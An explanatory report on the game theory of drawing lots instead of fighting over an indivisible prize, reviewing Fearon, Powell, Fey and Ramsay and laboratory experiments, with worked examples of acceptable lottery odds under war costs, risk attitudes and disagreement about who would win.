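# Setting lottery odds for an indivisible prize when the rivals disagree about who would win

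## The problem: one prize, two claimants and a costly fight

Some disputes are over an *indivisible prize*, which only one side can have. Two princes may claim the same throne, for example, or two peoples the same holy place. When both claimants are able to fight, the dispute may end because one gives way or because they go to war. They could also draw lots, which would give one of them the prize without the losses of a war.

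People settle real stakes this way more often than one might expect. In some places a coin flip decides a tied election, or picks the winner of a government contract when two companies tender equal offers, as Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, point out. They also recall that the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's once played rock-paper-scissors for a contract to sell art worth $17.8 million. (Their reading of the Delphic oracle as a randomising device for quarrelling Greek cities is more speculative.)

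Whether a claimant agrees to a lottery depends on the odds. A side that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning a war has little reason to accept a coin flip, but one that puts its chance at 10% would gladly accept. Most of the theory about which odds both sides would accept comes from political scientists who study the causes of war.

### War as a costly lottery

The starting point is a puzzle that Fearon (1995) put at the centre of the subject in *Rationalist Explanations for War*: why do rivals fight instead of settling beforehand? Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever the result, both would have been better off with that same result and no war.

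Fearon treats war as a costly gamble. In his example, two people bargain over $100. They can agree on a division, or either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, and a player who cares only about the average outcome should refuse any offer below $30. Every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 makes both players better off than fighting, because it saves the $40 that war would cost them in total.

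In the general version, sides A and B compete for a prize worth 1 to whoever holds it. A's *winning chance*, p, is the probability that A would win a war. The *war costs*, c_A and c_B, are what fighting costs each side as a fraction of the value it puts on the prize. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If A is offered a share x of the prize and B the remaining 1 − x, A prefers this to war when x is more than p − c_A. B prefers it when 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as x being less than p + c_B. Any x between those two limits is better than war for both sides, and the limits are c_A + c_B apart. In the $100 example, p is 0.5 and each cost is 0.2, so the limits are 0.3 and 0.7.

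The costs c_A and c_B are fractions of the prize's value to each side, so they depend on how much the prize matters as well as on how much damage the war does. Fearon notes that two states with little to gain from beating each other have large c_A and c_B even if neither expects to suffer much.

### When nobody can split the prize

The $100 example works because money can be divided. If the prize is instead a single object worth $100 to each player, and neither has anything else to offer in compensation, the only peaceful outcomes are that A gets the object or that B gets it. Whoever goes without it receives nothing, and would rather fight because a war is worth $30. No peaceful outcome now falls in the range between $30 and $70.

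Awarding the prize outright can still keep the peace if war is costly enough. A side will give up the prize when its cost of war exceeds its expected winnings, so if war in the example cost each player $60, either would rather give up the object than fight. An outright award may not keep the peace when war is fairly cheap and both sides have a decent chance of winning.

Fearon accepted that this could logically explain war, but he doubted that it explains many wars, because states mostly quarrel over several things at once and can also pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Where a prize does seem indivisible, Fearon suspects that the cause usually lies in domestic politics. The quarrel that set off the Franco-Prussian War was about which prince would take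 the Spanish throne, and in principle the two candidates could have reigned in turns, three years for one and one for the other. Fearon says that doubtless nobody thought of proposing this, and that alternating kings would have broken too many conventions for the arrangement to work at home.

In the same passage, he suggests that if an issue allows only two resolutions, choosing between them at random or alternating them could create the missing intermediate bargains. His example is the Mafia, whose dons apparently avoided expensive internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among the families. The rest of the work on this subject builds on this suggestion.

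### Powell's argument for the lottery

Fearon did not develop the idea further. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned it into a proper argument and concluded that indivisibility alone never explains a war.

Suppose a territory worth 1 must go entirely to A or entirely to B. If they fight, A gets it with probability p and B gets it with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value, so the winner gets something worth 1 − d. On average, then, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

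Instead of fighting, the two could hold a draw that awards the undamaged territory to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p. The draw is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, so compared with war, A gains pd and B gains (1 − p)d. Both gains are positive as long as fighting destroys something and each side has some chance of winning. For example, if A's chance of winning is 0.6 and war destroys a quarter of the territory's value, war is worth 0.45 to A and 0.30 to B, while the draw is worth 0.60 and 0.40. Their combined gain is the quarter that war would have destroyed.

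Powell lets the two sides settle the matter through any process, however complicated, so long as neither has information that the other lacks. For each side, the process comes down to the chance that A ends up with the prize, the chance that B does, and the average fraction of the prize's value lost in either case. A lottery with the same chances and no losses is better for both. Even a side that enjoys gambling prefers the lottery, because it offers the same gamble without the losses.

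Powell was answering a growing literature that traces some conflicts to indivisibility itself, and he mentions Hassner's work on sacred places and Toft's on ethnic violence over territory. He seems to be right on the narrow point, since anyone who blames a war on the nature of the prize still has to explain why the two sides did not draw lots for it. The older view is still taught, though. *Bargaining Model of War*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides from spring 2023, lists indivisible goods with uncertainty and shifting power as a separate cause of war. The slides model war itself as a lottery but leave out the option of a peaceful draw for the indivisible good, even though an earlier slide shows that p can stand for a share of the resource or for a chance at all of it, with the same expected value.

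Powell's argument assumes that both sides assign the same probability, p, to a given side's victory. He defends this in a footnote, reasoning that they will agree on the chances if neither has information that the other lacks. He compares the rivals to two parties to a broken contract, who will prefer binding arbitration to an expensive trial as long as their chances are roughly the same in both. The comparison works if the two lawyers agree about the chances at trial. If each lawyer is confident of winning, it is unclear which chances the arbitration should match.

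### The range of acceptable odds

For as long as the two sides do agree on p, Fearon's limits carry over directly from shares to chances. Write q for the *lottery odds*, the probability that A receives the prize in the draw; B receives it with probability 1 − q. A draw at odds q is worth q to A and 1 − q to B, at least if neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake. Both prefer it to war when q lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. This interval is the *acceptable range*. (In Powell's version the damage falls on the prize, so c_A is pd and c_B is (1 − p)d, and the numbers above give a range from 0.45 to 0.70.)

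The lottery odds q can differ from p. At q = p, each side keeps what it would have spent on the war. Within the range, A gets more of the joint savings as q rises and B gets more as q falls, so the two sides still have something to bargain over even if they agree completely about the war.

A fair coin flip may fall outside the range of odds that both sides would accept instead of fighting. Kimbrough and colleagues work this out for a contest in which each side chooses how much effort to spend, and its chance of winning rises with its effort and strength. The prize is worth 100, and either player can insist on the contest instead of a coin flip. The table lists two of their cases alongside Fearon's example, with costs as fractions of the prize.

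| Case | p | c_A and c_B | Acceptable range for q | Does a fair coin beat war for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon's $100 | 0.5 | 0.20 each | 0.30 to 0.70 | Yes |
| Kimbrough and colleagues, strengths 1.5 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.24 each | 0.36 to 0.84 | Yes |
| Kimbrough and colleagues, strengths 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 each | 0.64 to 0.96 | No |

In the lopsided case the stronger player expects 64 from the contest and only 50 from a fair coin, so it fights. Kimbrough and colleagues find that a fair coin stops preventing conflict when the weaker side has less than about 41 per cent of the stronger side's strength. In the lopsided case, a coin weighted to give the stronger player the prize 80 per cent of the time would leave both players better off than fighting, and they note that some such coin exists for any costly conflict.

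They also tested the fair coin on 180 students, who played in pairs for real money. The theory predicted that nearly matched pairs would always flip the coin and that lopsided pairs would always fight. The coin reduced conflict among the nearly matched pairs but did not end it. It also reduced conflict among the lopsided pairs, even though the stronger player gave up money on average by agreeing. The acceptable range therefore describes what a calculating claimant would accept, and is only a rough guide to what people do in a laboratory.

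### Why two sides might not share one p

A estimates its own chance of winning as p_A, and B estimates A's chance of winning as p_B. Four terms help to explain how these estimates can differ.

*Private information* is something that one side knows about its own strength or costs and the other does not. For example, a neighbour may have secretly promised A troops. Fearon's list also includes weapons, battle plans and a population's willingness to endure a long war.

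A *type* is one of the possible kinds of opponent a side may be facing. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, a senior British Foreign Office official quoted by Powell could not say whether Hitler would stop at the German-speaking lands or expand eastwards. A game theorist would say that Britain did not know which of two types of Germany it faced.

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before it receives its own information. Suppose A and B both start by putting the chance that A has the stronger army at one half. A then counts its guns and revises its estimate, while B, who cannot see them, keeps its estimate at one half. A and B have a *common prior* because they started with the same probability, even though they now disagree.

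Finally, a fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, made this definition standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, and each thinks she is the only one who has. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but everybody learns what the others know. Now suppose that each of two claimants has secretly obtained the same expert report, which puts p at 0.6. Their estimates match, but B may still expect A to hold out for 0.9, and may start arming for that reason. If a herald had read the report to both of them in one room, B would not have this fear.

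The rest of this report assumes, as Kimbrough and colleagues do in their model, that the loser accepts the result of the draw. Powell, however, thinks the real obstacle to such bargains is that the rivals cannot commit to accepting it.

Granting that, if both sides accept the same p, the problem is solved, because any positive cost of war leaves odds that both prefer to fighting. But each side has to judge a lottery by its own estimate. If A's estimate is p_A and B's is a different p_B, are there still odds that both will accept?

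## How war costs and attitudes to risk set the acceptable odds

Whether a disagreement about who would win rules out a lottery depends on how wide the range of acceptable odds was to begin with. A disagreement of ten percentage points may make one lottery unacceptable to a rival and leave another acceptable to both. We therefore continue to assume that the rivals agree on p while we work out what fixes the two ends of that range.

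### Each side's minimum odds

Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average number. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. Fearon assigns 1 to getting everything one wants and 0 to getting nothing.

On a scale where winning the prize is worth 1 to A and losing it is worth 0, a draw that A wins with probability q is worth q to A. This is true whether A is cautious or a gambler, because the draw has only those two results. A's minimum odds therefore equal its value for war, p − c_A. By the same reasoning, B will accept odds for A of at most p + c_B.

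If the costs stay the same, a change in A's chance of winning, p, shifts the range but leaves its width, c_A + c_B, unchanged. With costs of 0.1 each, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 when p is 0.5 and from 0.6 to 0.8 when p is 0.7. The range can also extend below 0 or above 1. If A has a 10% chance of winning and a war cost of 0.2, its minimum odds are −0.1, so it will accept any lottery.

Because c_A and c_B are fractions of the prize's value, a claimant's cost is lower the more it values the prize. Suppose a war over a shrine would cost each side 20 million, and p is 0.5. If both sides value the shrine at 100 million, both costs are 0.2 and the range is 0.30 to 0.70. If B values it at 400 million, c_B falls to 0.05 and the range becomes 0.30 to 0.55. B is no stronger than before, but it now rejects any lottery that gives A more than a 55% chance. If A also values the shrine at 400 million,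 the range narrows to 0.45 to 0.55. This is a problem for lotteries over thrones and holy places, the usual examples of indivisible prizes, because people value them very highly.

A fair coin prevents war only if 1/2 lies inside the range of odds that both sides accept. When A is the stronger side, this is true exactly when A's edge over an even chance, p − 1/2, is smaller than its war costs, c_A. B's costs do not matter, because B gains from a fair coin anyway. A claimant with a 60% chance of winning will accept the coin if its war costs equal a fifth of the prize's value, but refuse if they equal a twentieth.

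### Costs to the claimants and damage to the prize

The formula so far subtracts the same war cost from A's payoff whether A wins or loses. In the kind of war Powell describes, fighting destroys part of the prize, so only the winner bears the loss.

If each side bears a fixed cost of 0.1, or if the fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the range at p = 0.5 is 0.40 to 0.60. At p = 0.9, the fixed costs give a range of 0.80 to 1.00. B is then indifferent between fighting and conceding, because its 10% chance of winning is worth no more than the cost of fighting. If the fighting destroys a fifth of the prize instead, the range is 0.72 to 0.92. B will not accept less than an 8% chance in the draw, because it bears no cost if it fights and loses. An underdog with high fixed costs may therefore concede, but one whose war would only damage the prize never will, as long as it has some chance of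 winning and something would be left to win.

Powell also allows the damage to depend on who wins. Suppose B holds a palace and would burn half of it before surrendering, while a successful defence would destroy only a tenth. If p is 0.6, war is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to B, so both would accept a lottery that gives A odds between 0.30 and 0.64. The width of this range, 0.34, is the fraction of the palace that war would destroy on average. If war destroyed only a tenth whoever won, A's minimum odds would be 0.54. B's threat makes A willing to accept worse odds without changing B's limit, so B gains as long as A believes the threat.

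Costs may also depend on p. In the contest that Kimbrough and colleagues analyse, the players choose how much to spend on fighting. At equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing its own spending, each spends p(1 − p) of the prize's value, so the range of acceptable odds runs from p² to p(2 − p). Evenly matched players would each spend a quarter of the prize's value, wasting half of it between them, so they have a wide range of lotteries to choose from. As the contest becomes more lopsided, the weaker player makes less effort, the war costs less and the range narrows.

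### Dislike of risk

Fearon's claimants can divide what they are fighting over, and a dislike of risk only makes it easier for them to reach a bargain. War is a gamble between everything and nothing, so claimants who dislike risk will take a smaller sure share to avoid it. This lowers the least that each side will accept and widens the range of divisions acceptable to both. Fearon notes that two such claimants could find a bargain even if war cost them nothing.

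A lottery over an indivisible prize doesn't spare a cautious claimant from gambling, because whoever loses the draw gets nothing. If war costs nothing, a draw in which a side's chance of winning, q, equals its chance of winning the war, p, is the same gamble as war. No other odds suit both sides, however much they dislike risk. Attitudes to risk matter only because the cost of war may hurt a winner and a loser by different amounts.

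Take a claimant A with the utility function u(x) = −exp(−2x), where x is what A ends up with, the prize counts as 1 and war costs 0.2. The curve is steep at low x and flattens out as x rises, so A dislikes risk. There are four ways things can end for A:

| Result for A | x | u(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the draw | 1 | −0.135 |
| Loses the draw | 0 | −1 |
| Wins the war | 0.8 | −0.202 |
| Loses the war | −0.2 | −1.492 |

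For the cautious claimant, a draw at odds q has an average utility of −1 + 0.865q. At p = 0.5, war has an average utility of −0.847, so the lowest odds this claimant would accept are 0.153/0.865, or about 0.18. That is below the 0.30 a risk-neutral claimant would require. At p = 0.9, war averages −0.331 and the cautious claimant's minimum rises to 0.669/0.865, or about 0.77, which is above the risk-neutral minimum of 0.70.

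To see why this reverses, put the numbers back on the scale where having the prize is 1 and having nothing is 0. The war cost of 0.2 then takes 0.077 from a winner and 0.569 from a loser. A winner hardly notices the bill, because it already has the prize, but the same bill on top of a defeat hurts a great deal. A's cost of war is the average of the two, weighted by its chances:

c_A = 0.077p + 0.569(1 − p)

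To avoid war, A would accept lottery odds as much as 0.32 below p when p = 0.5, and 0.13 below when p = 0.9. The gap matches the risk-neutral figure of 0.2 when p is about 0.75. Below that point, A is more willing to draw lots than if it were risk-neutral, because it fears paying for a lost war. Above it, A is less willing, because it expects to win and the cost of war looks small next to the prize.

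The next table compares these minimum odds with the smallest sure share that the same claimant would accept if the prize could be divided. It also includes a claimant who likes risk, with u(x) = exp(2x).

| What A will accept instead of war | p | Neutral about risk | Dislikes risk | Likes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sure share | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Smallest sure share | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
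| Lowest lottery odds | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Lowest lottery odds | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

Two evenly matched leaders who like risk would each demand 52% of a divisible prize, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon excludes such leaders from his result and thinks they are rare, though he suggests Hitler may have been one. Powell's lottery still works for them, because each would accept only a 28% chance of winning the prize.

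Whether dislike of risk makes claimants more or less willing to draw lots depends on who bears the cost of war. If war damages the prize and has no other cost, the loser bears none of it, and dislike of risk always narrows the range of acceptable odds. When the fighting destroys a fifth of the prize and p is 0.5, risk-neutral rivals accept odds from 0.40 to 0.60, while two claimants with the cautious utility function above accept only 0.46 to 0.54. If the whole cost falls on the loser, as when a defeated pretender loses his estates or his life, dislike of risk always makes the claimants more willing to draw lots.

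Fearon's formula subtracts the same cost, c_A, measured in utility, from both victory and defeat. With such costs, the limits p − c_A and p + c_B hold for a lottery whatever either side's attitude to risk. This is a reasonable way to count some costs, such as soldiers' deaths, which may grieve a government about equally whether it wins or loses. It is less suitable for a war debt, which a winner can pay out of the conquered province.

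### Stalemates, ruined prizes and unknown chances

A war may also end with the prize destroyed, or with neither side able to take it.

Agreement is easier when war might destroy the prize. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.5, B would win with probability 0.3, and the prize would be destroyed with probability 0.2. If each side also pays a cost of 0.1, war is worth 0.4 to A and 0.2 to B, so both would accept a lottery that gives A any chance q from 0.4 to 0.8. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs and the 0.2 chance of destruction, because a lottery always awards the prize to someone.

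If the claimants do not mind a stalemate much, there may be no odds that both will accept. For example, each side might care mostly that the other should not have the shrine, and so value having it at 1, leaving it empty at 0.8, and losing it to the other side at 0. If war would give each side the shrine a quarter of the time, end in a stalemate that leaves it empty half the time, and cost each side 0.05, then war is worth 0.25 + 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.6 to each. Each side therefore needs at least a 0.6 chance of winning a lottery. Those chances add up to 1.2, but a draw between the two claimants can give them only 1 in total, so no odds are acceptable to both.

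Powell addresses this in a footnote, where he says the lottery should copy the probabilities of all the war's possible outcomes. Here that means adding a third outcome, in which the shrine stays empty. A lottery with the same chances as the war would be worth 0.65 to each side. (These two would do better still to agree to leave the shrine empty without a draw, which is worth 0.8 to each.) A lottery that only picks a winner can therefore fail when war has a possible result that both sides could accept, and the remedy is to add that result to the lottery.

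War also differs from a lottery in that nobody knows its exact odds. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one whose odds they can only guess, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose both sides know only that p, A's chance of winning a war, is between 0.4 and 0.6, and each judges war by the figure that is worse for itself. A then assumes that p is 0.4, and B that it is 0.6. With war costs of 0.1 each, both sides would accept a lottery that gives A any chance from 0.3 to 0.7, a range twice as wide as if both knew that p was 0.5. Known odds therefore give a lottery an advantage over war similar to the one a sure share has over a gamble. The effect reverses if both sides are confident and each judges war by the figure that suits it better. A then assumes that p is 0.6, and B that it is 0.4, and the only lottery odds both would accept are exactly 0.5.

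### What students did with a fair coin

In their laboratory test of the fair coin, Kimbrough and colleagues used a kind of contest that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Two players compete for a prize of 100 francs, the laboratory's currency, and each spends a nonrefundable amount to try to win it. A player's chance of winning is their strength times their spending, divided by the sum of that product for both players. If both spend 10 francs, a player with strength 4 beats an opponent with strength 1 80% of the time.

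The 180 students came from a private university in the United States. Each played 30 rounds. After the first 15, they changed partners, and the stronger and weaker players swapped roles. The experimenters ran four versions of the game. The ratio of the players' strengths was either 1.5 to 1 or 4 to 1, and the pair either had to fight or could first choose a fair coin flip. If both players chose the coin flip, its result was binding. If either refused, they fought.

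The table sets the predictions for the version with the coin beside what happened.

| Strengths | Conflict predicted | Conflict observed | Stronger player chose to fight | Weaker player chose to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 0% | 40% | 33% | 13% |
| 4 to 1 | 100% | 63% | 60% | 6% |

Weaker players behaved roughly as predicted. Most of the deviations came from stronger players, who often fought when the coin was the better choice and took the coin when fighting was better.

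Some of this is probably error, which Kimbrough and colleagues offer as one explanation. When the theory predicts that conflict never happens, any mistake adds conflict, and when it predicts that conflict always happens, any mistake that leads both players to choose the coin reduces it. They also point out that the stronger player had little to gain from choosing correctly. In a lopsided pair the coin was worth 14 francs less to that player than fighting, and in a nearly matched pair it was worth 14 francs more. At the experiment's exchange rate 14 francs is 56 cents, and the experimenters paid out only 4 of the 30 rounds, so a correct decision earned a student about seven cents on average, too little to expect everyone to get it right.

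Actual fights also cost more than the equilibrium calculation predicted. In lopsided pairs without the coin, the two players together spent about 45 francs a round, not 32. The stronger player averaged 55 francs instead of the expected 64, and the weaker one lost slightly more than it won. Going by those figures, the stronger player's minimum odds were about 0.55, so a fair coin's 0.5 was only slightly too low. This may help to explain why so many stronger players accepted the coin, though those who fought when it was available averaged 62 francs. Stronger players in lopsided pairs fought more often in later rounds, which brought them closer to the prediction.

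Kimbrough and colleagues reject dislike of risk as an explanation. They argue that it would reduce conflict in both kinds of pair, and the nearly matched pairs fought too much. The calculation above gives a further reason to reject it. Suppose that each player's spending stays at the equilibrium level and that the stronger player in a lopsided pair has the cautious utility function. Its minimum odds rise from 0.64 to 0.67, because it expects to pay as a winner. In a nearly matched pair they fall from 0.36 to 0.26. Caution of this sort should have produced slightly more fighting where the students fought too little, and less fighting where they fought too much. (With a prize worth four dollars, nobody had much reason for caution anyway.)

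They also considered that people tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones. A stronger player who underrates their 80% chance of winning might well settle for the coin, but this would not explain the extra fighting in the nearly matched pairs, where the chances were close to even. Their suggestions for further research include a test with an unfair coin.

### What students did with a proposed split

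*Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) came closer to that test, though it offered players sure shares instead of a weighted draw. Students at Munich universities played in pairs for 549 points, and any pair that failed to agree fought a Tullock contest. The players' predicted chances of winning the contest were 5/9 and 4/9 in some pairs, and 7/9 and 2/9 in others.

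In one arrangement the laboratory proposed a division of the points that matched the winning chances, and a contest followed if either player turned it down. (If only one did, the computer imposed the split anyway a tenth of the time, so that each player's answer counted whatever the other did.) The proposal gives each player the same gain over fighting, and corresponds to setting q equal to p in a lottery. In the other arrangement, both players named the share they wanted, and they fought if the two demands came to more than 549. In a further version of the second arrangement, the players saw a suggested division before naming their demands but were free to ignore it. These were the rates of conflict:

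| Arrangement | Nearly equal strengths | Very unequal strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory proposes a split that matches the winning chances | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Players name their own demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |
| Players name their own demands after seeing a suggested split | 32.0% | 51.2% |

When the proposal followed the balance of strength, inequality made almost no difference to how often people fought. The theory leads us to expect this, because the offer moves with the range. But a third of the pairs still fought, which the theory does not predict. Anyone who rejected one of these offers gave up money on average, and most of those who did were weaker players. In the very unequal pairs, 33% of weaker players turned down 122 points for a contest that should have been worth about 27 to them, while only 9% of stronger players refused their offers.

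Herbst and colleagues think that these players disliked finishing behind their opponents. Accepting the split meant they would certainly finish the round behind, while fighting gave them some chance of finishing ahead. They connect this with Alan Grafen's "desperado effect" in animal contests, where an animal that would always lose out by giving way fights against the odds. If they are right, a lottery should suit such players better than a split because, like fighting, it gives the underdog a chance at the whole prize. The low rate at which weaker players fought in the American experiment fits this idea, but it is weak evidence because the coin was a generous offer to them. Neither experiment included a draw weighted by strength.

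Proposals that ignored the balance of strength did worse. When nearly equal players saw the split intended for very unequal ones, 62% of the weaker players rejected it, although it was worth slightly more to them than fighting. When very unequal players saw the split intended for nearly equal ones, the stronger player was offered 305 points and could expect about 333 from fighting. The theory predicts that all the stronger players would refuse this offer, but only 45% did. As with the American students and the coin, many people accepted slightly less than they could expect from fighting.

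Between nearly equal players, an equal split was no better at preventing conflict than a split that matched their chances of winning. The conflict rates were 36.8% and 33.6%. The equal split did change who refused, with 35% of the slightly stronger players refusing and only 8% of the slightly weaker ones. Herbst and colleagues compare the 36.8% rate with the 40% rate for the fair coin in the American experiment, where the gap in strength was slightly larger.

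Players who named their own demands fought least when they were close in strength. Two-thirds of the demands in those pairs were for half the prize, and nearly half the pairs split it equally. In the very unequal pairs, only 13% of demands were for half, the players had no other obvious number to settle on, and more than half the pairs fought. Those that agreed split the points at about 312 to 178 on average. The stronger player therefore got a little less than the 319 that such players averaged in the contests, and the weaker one got nearly all the benefit of avoiding a fight. Recommending a split without binding the players to it hardly changed how often they fought. A take-it-or-leave-it offer to both players reduced the rate from 53% to 36%.

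## When both sides expect to win

When the two sides disagree about who would win, the two ends of the acceptable range rest on different estimates. A needs odds of at least p_A − c_A, and B will let A have odds of up to p_B + c_B. Some odds suit both sides only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum:

p_A − c_A ≤ p_B + c_B

Rearranging gives the condition for any lottery to be acceptable:

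p_A − p_B ≤ c_A + c_B

The left-hand side is the *optimism gap*. A puts its own chance of winning at p_A and B puts its own at 1 − p_B, so the gap is the amount by which the two estimates exceed one when added together. The right-hand side is the width of the acceptable range when the rivals agree, and each percentage point of optimism gap narrows the range by one point.

Suppose war would cost each side 0.15 of the prize's value. If A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is 0.5, the gap between their estimates is 0.2, which is less than the combined costs of 0.3. A will accept a lottery that gives it at least a 0.55 chance, and B will accept one that gives A at most 0.65, so a lottery at 0.6 suits both. If A's estimate is 0.8 and B's is 0.4, the gap is 0.4, which is more than the combined costs. A now needs at least 0.65 and B will accept at most 0.55, so they cannot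 agree on a lottery.

Even when both sides expect to win, some lottery would leave both better off than war. If one side's true probability of winning, p, is 0.6, giving it any lottery odds between 0.45 and 0.75 is better for both sides than fighting. Fearon points out that rational leaders should know that such bargains exist even when their estimates conflict. They don't know which odds fall in that range.

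A gap between the two sides' estimates can prevent a lottery even if one side expects to lose. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.45, B puts A's chance at 0.2, and war costs each side 0.1, A needs at least a 0.35 chance in the lottery and B will give A no more than 0.30. Pessimism on both sides widens the range of odds they would both accept. If each side gives itself only a 0.4 chance, the gap is −0.2 and the range is 0.2 wider than the costs alone would make it.

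The more both sides value the prize, the smaller the gap they can tolerate. In the earlier shrine example, the largest tolerable gap is 0.4 if both value the shrine at 100 million, but only 0.1 if both value it at 400 million.

If the only loss from war is damage to the prize, and fighting destroys a fraction d of its value, A expects p_A(1 − d) from war and B expects (1 − p_B)(1 − d). Some lottery is acceptable to both sides as long as these add up to no more than 1, so the gap p_A − p_B must not exceed d/(1 − d). If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, the limit is 0.25, not 0.2. The limit is higher than d because a more confident side thinks it more likely to end up with the damaged prize, and so expects to lose more from the damage.

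### Bias, complexity and private information

In Fearon's extreme case, two people bargain over $100, and each is certain of winning a fight that would cost both sides $20 each, so both insist on at least $80. This raises the question of how two rational sides could both expect to win.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon observes that Blainey attributed the disagreement to moods and an evasion of reality, which are not rational causes. For example, leaders may believe nationalist talk that their soldiers are braver than the enemy's.

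Even without such bias, war is complicated enough that analysts on the two sides may know the same facts about a new weapon and still disagree about how it will affect a battle. The third source of disagreement is private information, such as a secret alliance.

Fearon counts only private information as a rational source of conflicting estimates. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two rational agents with the same information about an event should give it the same probability. (This assumes that they share a prior, and a later section drops that assumption.) If two general staffs study the same evidence and one arrives at a probability of 0.8 and the other at 0.4, at least one has failed to work out what the evidence implies. Fearon finds such failures entirely plausible, but he treats them as limits on people's reasoning and wants to explain how war could occur without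 them.

### What a willingness to fight gives away

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue against a simple explanation of war based on private information. In that explanation, each side has good news about its own army, and their estimates of who would win, though reasonable given that news, are too far apart for both to accept a lottery. Fey and Ramsay object that each side should also learn from the other's readiness to fight.

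They illustrate the argument with dice. Alice and Bob each roll one die and see only their own number. Each then says whether to bet on having the higher number, and the bet goes ahead only if both agree. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, a tie pays nothing, and each pays a fee of less than 1/6 for playing. Alice rolls a 4. That beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two, so the bet looks worth 1/6 to her, more than the fee. Bob would reason the same way and bet if he rolled a 4, 5 or 6.

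But if Bob bets only on a 4 or higher, Alice cannot win with a 4, so she should decline. Bob should decline with a 4 too. A 5 can then meet only a 5 or a 6, so it cannot win either. A 6 can then only tie with another 6, and the fee turns a tie into a loss, so neither player ever bets.

The same reasoning applies to armies. Suppose each side's army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only its own commanders know which. A's winning chance is:

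| | B is strong | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A is strong | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A is weak | 0.2 | 0.5 |

War costs each side 0.1, and either side can avoid it by asking for a fair draw. If A is strong and knows nothing about B, it puts its chance of winning at 0.65, the average of 0.5 and 0.8. A strong B also gives itself 0.65, so it puts A's chance at 0.35. The two estimates of A's chance differ by 0.3, which is more than the combined costs of 0.2, so by the condition above no lottery is acceptable to both.

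However, a weak B expects 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25 from war and would ask for the draw. If B is willing to fight, A can infer that B is strong. A's chance of winning is then 0.5, so A expects 0.4 from war, less than the 0.5 it would get from the draw. A should ask for the draw, and a strong B should do so for the same reason.

Fey and Ramsay prove this for any pattern of private information, as long as the sides share a prior. In terms of a lottery, the proof runs as follows. Suppose that the two sides follow strategies that lead to war in some set of circumstances. War is public, so both sides know when they are in that set. A chooses to fight on everything it knows in each of these circumstances, so war must be worth at least as much to A as the draw on average across the whole set. Write P for A's average chance of winning across the set and Q for the average odds that the draw would have given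 it. Then

P − c_A ≥ Q, and for B, 1 − P − c_B ≥ 1 − Q

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 − c_A − c_B ≥ 1, which is impossible if war costs anything. The proof holds however the odds in the draw vary with the circumstances.

Fey and Ramsay show that war still cannot occur if leaders sometimes ignore unpleasant news, or fail to notice that the absence of a report is itself informative. Optimism leads to war only if leaders make a stranger error. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, A would win in situation 2 and lose in situations 1 and 3. In situation 2, A knows which situation it is in. In situation 1 it thinks it may be in 1 or 2, and in situation 3 it thinks it may be in 2 or 3. So whenever A is going to lose, it thinks it may be in situation 2, because it doesn't realize that in situation 2 it would have known. With the probabilities in the example, A then puts its chance of winning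 at 3/5, while B, who cannot tell the three situations apart, puts its own at 4/7. If war costs each of them 0.05, both would turn down a fair draw.

Fey and Ramsay conclude that historians should be wary of blaming optimism for wars such as the First World War. They quote the German general Moltke, who saw no alternative to fighting before Russia grew stronger. A leader who thinks that way has trouble trusting any future settlement, but he need not be overconfident.

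### Can one side impose peace?

Fey and Ramsay's result depends on the assumptions that war occurs only if both sides stand firm and that the terms of the peaceful settlement don't depend on how either side behaved in the crisis. They made these assumptions to exclude causes of war other than optimism. For example, if a side that stands firm against a conciliatory opponent gets the whole prize, both may stand firm and fight even though each knows that its chances are even.

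Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the result comes entirely from these two assumptions. In the example above, suppose A is strong and B is weak. When B asks for the fair draw, A learns that B is weak. War is now worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to A, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules A has to accept a draw worth 0.5.

Slantchev and Tarar give an even simpler example, in which neither side has any private information. Each side has an even chance of winning a war that costs each of them 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The side that gets 0.2 would rather fight, but the game ends in peace because its opponent can refuse to fight. The objection is fair, because real states cannot usually prevent an attack by declining to fight, and a claimant to a throne cannot hold a rival to a coin toss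 that the rival considers worse than war.

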